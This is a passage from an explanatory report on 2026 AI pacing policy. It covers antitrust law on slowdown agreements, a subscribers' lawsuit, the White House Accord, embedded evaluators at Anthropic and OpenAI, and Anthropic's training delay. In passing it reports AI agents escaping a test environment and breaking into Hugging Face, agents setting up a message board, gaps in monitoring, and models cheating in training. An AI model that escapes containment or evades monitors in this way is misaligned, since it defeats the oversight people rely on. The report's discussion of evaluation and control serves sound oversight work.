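One objection, as the headline suggests, is that the list of traits could cover models already in use. A broad list would stop companies from approaching the forbidden level unnoticed, but it would also ban useful products. The bill would not bind developers in China either, so Bessent's objection applies in full unless an international agreement accompanies the bill.

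Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that experts feared Congress was fast running out of time to regulate before the November midterm elections. Members of Congress who wanted action also differed in their views. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who had endorsed the staff statement in August, wanted mandatory rules rather than a ban.

The bill had not become law by early December. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. It would target the acceleration that worries Amodei most without restricting ordinary products, but lawmakers would have to decide how much AI assistance to allow. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. Banning AI-written code would stop much of the industry's routine work, but a ban only on fully automated research might take effect too late. Sanders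 kept pressing for the broader measure, calling AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again demanding a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

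## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". An AI company may develop its own models as slowly as it likes, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with a competitor that both will slow down.

### Why an agreement to hold back is risky

Since 1911, the Supreme Court has read section 1 of the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade, because almost any contract restrains trade a little. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or cutting output, are illegal in themselves, or "per se". For these, a plaintiff has to prove that the competitors made the agreement but not that it harmed competition, and the Justice Department can prosecute the people responsible.

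Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition. The defendants can respond that the agreement also helps competition, and the plaintiff can then argue that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

An agreement to delay AI models closely resembles an agreement to cut output, except that customers lose quality instead of quantity. The car industry offers a partial precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by accepting a ban on any such agreement. European law is more explicit, because the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than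 the law required.

Unlike the carmakers, who were holding back equipment that would have protected the public, the AI companies would be holding back something they consider dangerous. That is a big moral difference, but it might not be a valid legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence without deciding whether the association was right about the danger. Congress had chosen competition, so the engineers could not justify their rule by arguing that competition was harmful.

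Amodei makes a similar argument for pacing, that competition pushes companies to move faster than safety research can. A judge could accept everything in his essay and still reject that argument as a legal defence.

The companies would do better to argue that a safety measure helps competition. A common security test, for example, would let a hospital compare the security of two models, so their developers would have to compete on it. The companies could also argue that a short delay protects competition in the long run because a disaster would destroy the market, but that argument is close to the one the engineers lost.

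An agreement to slow frontier development can work only if nearly every leading developer joins, but the more of them join, the less competition remains. Under guidelines from 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC normally did not challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI together would almost certainly hold well over that share.

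### Four kinds of coordination

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources could all reduce catastrophic risks, but that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating even when the benefit is clear. Their legal risk depends on what they share or agree to do.

| Form of coordination | Example | Legal risk |
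|---|---|---|
| Separate delays | Two companies each hold back a model for their own reasons | Very low, if they have no understanding with each other |
| Sharing safety findings | One company tells the others how its agents escaped a test | Low, unless the talk turns to future products |
| Common testing standards | Companies agree on how to test models for hacking ability | Low to moderate, depending on who writes the standard and what it requires |
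| An agreed cap | Companies agree on a largest training run or an earliest release date | High |

Section 1 requires an agreement, so a company does not violate it just by copying a rival's delay. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint about parallel conduct cannot go forward unless it alleges facts that suggest an agreement. The August training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic look like separate decisions because each company was responding to its own incidents. The waiting period that Anthropic adopted alone in November also looks like a separate decision.

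A company takes a bigger legal risk if it announces that it will delay a model provided its rivals do the same than if it announces a delay without conditions. A conditional promise is the natural way out of a prisoner's dilemma, but it is also the kind of announcement that most resembles an offer to collude. Anthropic's June statement that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so somewhat resembles such an offer, though it named no terms that a rival could accept.

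Competitors can lawfully share safety findings more easily than release plans. OpenAI could tell Google how its agents had set up a message board, and which monitor would have caught them, without weakening competition between the two. But if OpenAI added that it would therefore delay its next model until March, Google could adjust its own schedule. *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026), a submission to the antitrust agencies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes much the same distinction. The firm asks the agencies to protect joint evaluation and the sharing of information about AI misuse, but to keep treating exchanges of future price, output and innovation plans as "highly suspect". Safety findings and product plans can be hard to separate, because a warning about an unreleased model also reveals that the model exists and what it can do.

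Courts usually judge shared standards by their effects, since standards often help buyers. But companies can abuse the process. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court later refused them immunity from antitrust law. Leading AI companies could similarly choose tests that suit their own models and that developers of open models can't pass.

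A standard can also work as a cap. If models must pass a security test before they go on sale, companies can still compete to pass first, but if every test must last six months regardless of the result, the standard delays all the companies equally.

An agreed cap directly limits what each company may build or when it may sell its products. Because such an agreement is unfamiliar, a judge might weigh its effects rather than condemn it automatically, but the engineers' case and the companies' large share of the market would then count against them. The limits on progress that Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on would be caps of this kind, unless governments impose them.

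### The request for a waiver

Amodei wrote that the American government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, and that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

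Altman and Amodei could both be right. Companies can share findings and design tests without a waiver, as Altman suggests, but some of the conversations Amodei has in mind may be legally riskier. Neither statement shows that the companies could lawfully agree on how fast to develop AI.

On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of the combination. Reuters reported that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). His objection is strong against an exemption that lets the leading companies limit competition, but weaker against one that only lets them discuss how their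 agents escape.

The scope of the request therefore matters, and accounts of it differ. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond Amodei's waiver for conversations. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026) treated the request for an exemption as a ruse but still proposed a way to structure safety talks.

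American officials had not rejected all cooperation. One senior official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In the same article, the EU's antitrust chief said that competition in AI reduces risk, which is nearly the opposite of Amodei's premise.

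In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted that the Justice Department and the FTC were also replacing their guidelines from 2000. The agencies had asked for public comments in February, before the September essay. In reply, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, requested clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. A safe harbour is a category of conduct that the agencies agree in advance not to challenge.

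### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Musk's chatbot Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies broke section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for three times their losses and a court order against the alleged agreement.

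Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. They also cite the July staff statement because executives of several companies signed it. Their other evidence is a working group of company representatives, which they say had met regularly since July. On 15 September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

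The plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence. They argue that Amodei asked for a waiver because he knew the plan was legally risky, and that the companies showed their intent by going ahead without one.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to a company slowing down by itself, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They say they have no complaint about companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

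The claimed loss is unusual because subscription prices did not rise. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for continuing improvements, so they overpay if the companies agree to slow them. Suppose an agreement makes a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less each month to 10 million people. The loss is $120 million a year, or $360 million once a court triples it. To prove any loss, the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), they concede that the alleged agreement had not yet affected any product when they sued.

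The public evidence of a conspiracy looks weak. The September endorsements were vague, and Musk's reply was three words long. The waiver request doesn't prove much either, because a cautious company asks about the law before acting, and American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government.

The direct contacts between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are more promising for the plaintiffs. If the companies discussed only monitoring and tests, their legal risk is probably low, but discussing release dates would be riskier. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' internal messages to find out what they discussed.

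Levine reported that by 3 October the companies had received the complaint but had not responded, and no judge had approved the case as a class action. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other companies' responses on 15 October. The court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

### The experts' answers

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026). The Chamber did not name the experts or give a count, so its summary is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

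Several respondents wanted the agencies to answer requests for business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought AI developers had already shown that their incentives do not keep the public safe, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance.

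The experts disagreed most sharply about whether existing law could already permit a safety agreement. One who objected to that reading said it invites agencies to weigh lost competition against a safer world, which the engineers' case arguably forbids and the agencies are not qualified to do. That expert also preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law. At least one other expert was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

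A favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented the subscribers from suing, because such guidance does not bind private plaintiffs.

### What the companies can do now

The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Each company can slow down on its own, publish its rule for doing so, and let embedded evaluators confirm that it follows the rule. An evaluator who works at several companies could tell the public whether each has kept its promises, but should not share one company's release plans with another.

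The companies can exchange findings about past incidents and defences, preferably with lawyers present to prevent discussion of future products. They can develop common tests through a standards body that is open to smaller developers and critics. They can also do safety research together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge such a project by its effects, and limits damages to actual losses if the members notify the government. However, the act does not generally cover an agreement that restricts the members' other research, so they could not use a joint laboratory to protect a cap on training.

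Companies can ask for a business review letter before starting anything riskier. During the pandemic in 2020, the antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent public health requests within seven days, so a quick reply is possible if officials choose to give one.

A common limit on the pace of AI development would need the government's help. The companies may lobby together for a law that sets one, and obeying that law would not be a conspiracy. The president could also act without a new law by sponsoring a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Companies that carry out such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. But the agreement would have to serve national defence, and the attorney general would have to find that nothing less harmful to competition could achieve its purpose.

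## September to November 2026: the White House accord, outside evaluators and contacts with China

On 29 September 2026, eleven days after subscribers sued over an alleged agreement to slow down, Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) there. The short pact commits them to checking their frontier models and having outsiders check their work. None of its reported terms concerns the speed of AI development.

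"Super intelligence" is simply Trump's new name for AI. He ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

### What the six companies signed

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, and Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir attended but did not sign, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

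The text fits on one page. As Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it calls for four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
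2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** oversees all this, receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The White House's approval does not by itself protect those meetings from antitrust law. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the companies committed to them regardless.

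Trump called the Accord "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that the Accord mentions no consequences for companies that break it. Companies can also apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) reported that Trump was also considering a ten-person safety committee, but it was unclear whether its decisions would have any force.

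Deutscher noted that the companies already followed several of the recommended practices. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests how the others might help. An internal team assigned to check OpenAI's monitoring would probably have noticed that the monitoring did not cover the tests in which the agents broke out, and an outside auditor could have found the gap if the team missed it. A board committee might have heard from the employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring. But none of the four layers would have required OpenAI to stop the test.

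### The Accord beside the Seoul commitments

All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, so the Accord adds to those promises and does not replace them.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Sixteen companies at first, later twenty, including three from China | Six American companies |
| Thresholds | Each company sets and explains its own | None reported |
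| Duty to stop | No further development or deployment if the risk cannot stay below the threshold | None reported; companies must fix the problems they find |
| Checks during training | "As appropriate" | Required |
| Outside checking | Companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Publication | Public reporting, with wide exceptions | No apparent duty to publish the findings |
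| Enforcement | No penalty | No penalty, but a reference to possible future law |
| Speed | No limit | No limit reported |

The Accord is stronger on checking because it calls for outside assessment and checks during training, both of which were largely optional in the Seoul text.

The Accord is weaker on limits. An auditor can confirm that a company's alarms work, but the Accord sets no level of danger at which the company must halt. A company that finds a serious problem can keep training the model while looking for a solution.

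### "A start" or the finished job

Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and treated the matter as settled.

The Accord's reference to future law leaves room for the rules Amodei wants. But the signatories also declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Meta had argued two weeks earlier when it opposed coordination. Sacks's reading more accurately described what the companies had agreed to do. Basu described the Accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of alarming safety failures.

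Anthropic then made Amodei's position harder to defend by commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the remark among several reasons to doubt the company. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, but maintained that a careful company has far more influence over its rivals when it is at the frontier. That may be true, but it gives every company that believes it a reason not to fall behind.

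In October, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement. It demanded an international agreement to slow AI down, which was much more than the Accord offered.

### Evaluators move into Anthropic

Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators went further than the Accord, because embedded evaluators have constant access, while an auditor can do its job in occasional visits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't assess those procedures just by testing the model.

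On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first partner for embedded evaluation, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would test models, their alignment and their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the success of the kind of products it will test. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

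METR, a nonprofit, has less of a conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. *Anthropic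 дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access") describes these terms (Сизов, 2026).

The publishing terms partly address Dave Karpf's objection that Anthropic could take away any power METR had over it. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but it can't suppress an unwelcome report while the terms are in force. METR can't fine the company or stop a training run.

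Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would let a second group check METR's work.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had begun under the older, more restrictive terms. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

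The reviewers' best guess, like Anthropic's own conclusion, was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

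Jurkovic and colleagues' reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several arguments, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

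That kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could do catastrophic damage, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If a more capable model raises the 1% to 50%, the overall risk becomes 5%, even though alignment and safeguards are no worse. This is a stronger argument for pacing than the September forecasts about a captured internet, because it doesn't depend on predicting a particular disaster.

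A second review, on 5 November, was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Both reviews support the case for outside evaluation. Anthropic let METR publish uncomfortable findings in the weeks before the company's stock offering. The October review also shows why access matters, since its assessment of the company's monitoring had to rely on the company's own description.

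### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

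The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and responded that talking to METR was his job, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

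The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them, and a researcher could break those rules even if talking to an evaluator was part of the job. A company could also use a confidentiality policy to punish someone for telling an evaluator too much. Deciding which happened here would require the researchers' messages and the policy in force when they sent them.

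Whatever the answer, an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving METR may decide to tell METR less. Some of the most useful warnings before the Hugging Face attack came from employees, so an evaluator could miss a lot if they stay silent. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would protect employees as well as the company's secrets.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

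On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four outside groups, all of which study how AI models behave:

- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring.
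- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That is far longer than the six days OpenAI allowed outside investigators in August.

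The pilot is also much more restrictive than the employee-like access that Altman promised on 12 September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same tools as the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records needed for the assessment |
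| Conversations with staff | Staff encouraged to share as they would with colleagues | Apollo may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Company's control over publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories set in advance | May request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
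| Evaluator's right to reply | May say whether a redaction is justified | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The rule about conversations could matter most. Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that someone turned off a monitor during a training run. Apollo can publish the gap in monitoring if it finds it in the records. Otherwise, if OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what. The rule keeps false rumours out of a public report, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that records often lack.

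METR's examination is also limited by its focus on one training run. The July attack came mostly from a research model, so the next problem could easily begin outside that run.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners and its decision to act when nobody was forcing it to. But he noted that the company presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, which is an easier standard to meet than Altman's pledge. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia could also meet the Accord's standard without giving anyone lasting, employee-like access.

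He was less impressed by Goodfire's role, which looked to him like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

### The hotline and the essay in *Qiushi*

The third step in Amodei's September plan was coordination with authoritarian governments. After a Chinese state visit to Washington that month, the White House announced steps to establish a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei applauded the move in November, while still urging Washington to keep restricting chip exports. In October, Bessent still described an incident warning system as something the United States would propose, so the arrangement may not have been far along.

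A hotline could be useful in an attack like July's. OpenAI did not come forward until five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. If the victim had been a Chinese bank or power company, Beijing might have spent those days suspecting the American government, and a quick call could have prevented a dangerous mistake.

A hotline is used after something has gone wrong. An agreement on the pace of AI development would need a limit, a way to measure development and inspectors to check compliance, and a hotline provides none of these. It might still give officials practice in discussing AI accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

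In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research body, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

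Two months earlier, China's foreign ministry had responded to Amodei's essay by warning against fearmongering. The *Qiushi* essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials see such fears only as an American trick, and a government that shares them has some reason to negotiate. But the essay is still further from an agreement than the hotline is, because it appeared in a party journal and binds no Chinese developer. The Chinese government could also agree with it entirely and still refuse to slow down while the United States was restricting China's access to chips.

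## 30 November 2026: Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

At the end of November 2026, with no international limit on the pace of AI in sight, Anthropic set a small one for itself. On Monday the 30th, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. He also outlined a law that would require more of every frontier company.

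By then, Anthropic was under pressure from former allies. On the day of its market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Jacob Coxon spoke to them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that METR had found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

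### Five principles for a law

Amodei wants the law to cover only companies at or near the frontier. Its first principle is risk assessment. A company would have to assess a new frontier model when training begins and when its own staff start using the model, and disclose serious incidents.

Under the second principle, testing and auditing, government agencies or organisations they license would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei's June proposal had covered only releases. He wants officials to follow a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

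The third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory at every frontier company, as Amodei had asked in September.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports all three in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He expects disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them. But he would rather have the government make those decisions than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

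The other two principles, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and "pacing the frontier", both concern the rate of progress but would work differently.

### A fixed wait or a safety condition

Companies already use AI to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI". He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

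He proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, to separate the two. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The pacing principle sets no fixed length for a slowdown. The government would slow development by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

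Suppose a company finishes a much more capable model with excellent safeguards on 1 March. Under a 60-day waiting period, the company could sell the model immediately but could not use it to improve the next one until 30 April. The pacing principle would not delay the model at all. If the safeguards were poor, the pacing principle could keep the model out of use for a year, while the waiting period would still end on 30 April.

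A waiting period gives people time even when nobody has spotted a danger, but the pacing principle works only if someone can tell whether a model's safeguards are good enough. In October, METR was not confident that Anthropic's own methods would detect a higher level of risk.

In September, Amodei had mentioned limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research as another way to pace frontier development. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause was warranted.

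Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. An agency could enforce one without first deciding whether a particular model was safe, although it would still have to separate AI research from other computing. The choice also matters to investors. Michael Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that a limit on computing would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds would not.

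Parekh also thinks the testing and pacing principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, and that this far-reaching idea got the least attention. The two principles resemble the Seoul promise to stop at a threshold, except that an agency would decide when a company had reached the threshold.

### What Anthropic promised to do alone

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Anthropic can also keep using older models for capabilities research. Amodei described this and Anthropic's other steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and said the company might lengthen the wait over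 time.

Much depends on how Anthropic interprets its own wording. Small upgrades might each fall short of advancing the frontier but together advance it a long way. Anthropic would also have to decide whether research with two purposes counted as capability research. Repairing a faulty training environment, for example, can make a model both less likely to cheat and better at its work.

The promise also covers only what Anthropic does with the model. If the company released a model during the 14 days, a rival could use it to write training code while Anthropic's researchers waited. The proposed law would prevent that because it restricts use of the model, not just its developer's conduct.

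The published accounts of the waiting period do not name an outside body that will verify it. The obvious candidates are the evaluators inside Anthropic, such as METR's team, who could look for signs that researchers had used a new model too early. Without such a check, outsiders must rely on Anthropic's word, as they did with the August pauses.

As a second step, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Smaller internal research projects continue, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January*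 (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had led to the delay. The weekend before, rumours had spread in the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reported that the company had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought the claims were probably overblown.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), published by CNN, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, a separate decision with no stated end date. That pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Several headlines wrongly described the training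 delay as a six-week pause in releasing a model.

Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and alongside the delay it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of the teams that build its models. If the staff don't return when pretraining starts, these transfers may slow capability work more than the new January date does. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, many of them found by its own models.

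Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But a company would lose that much only if none of its other work in those six weeks helped the next model.

### How much would a waiting period slow development?

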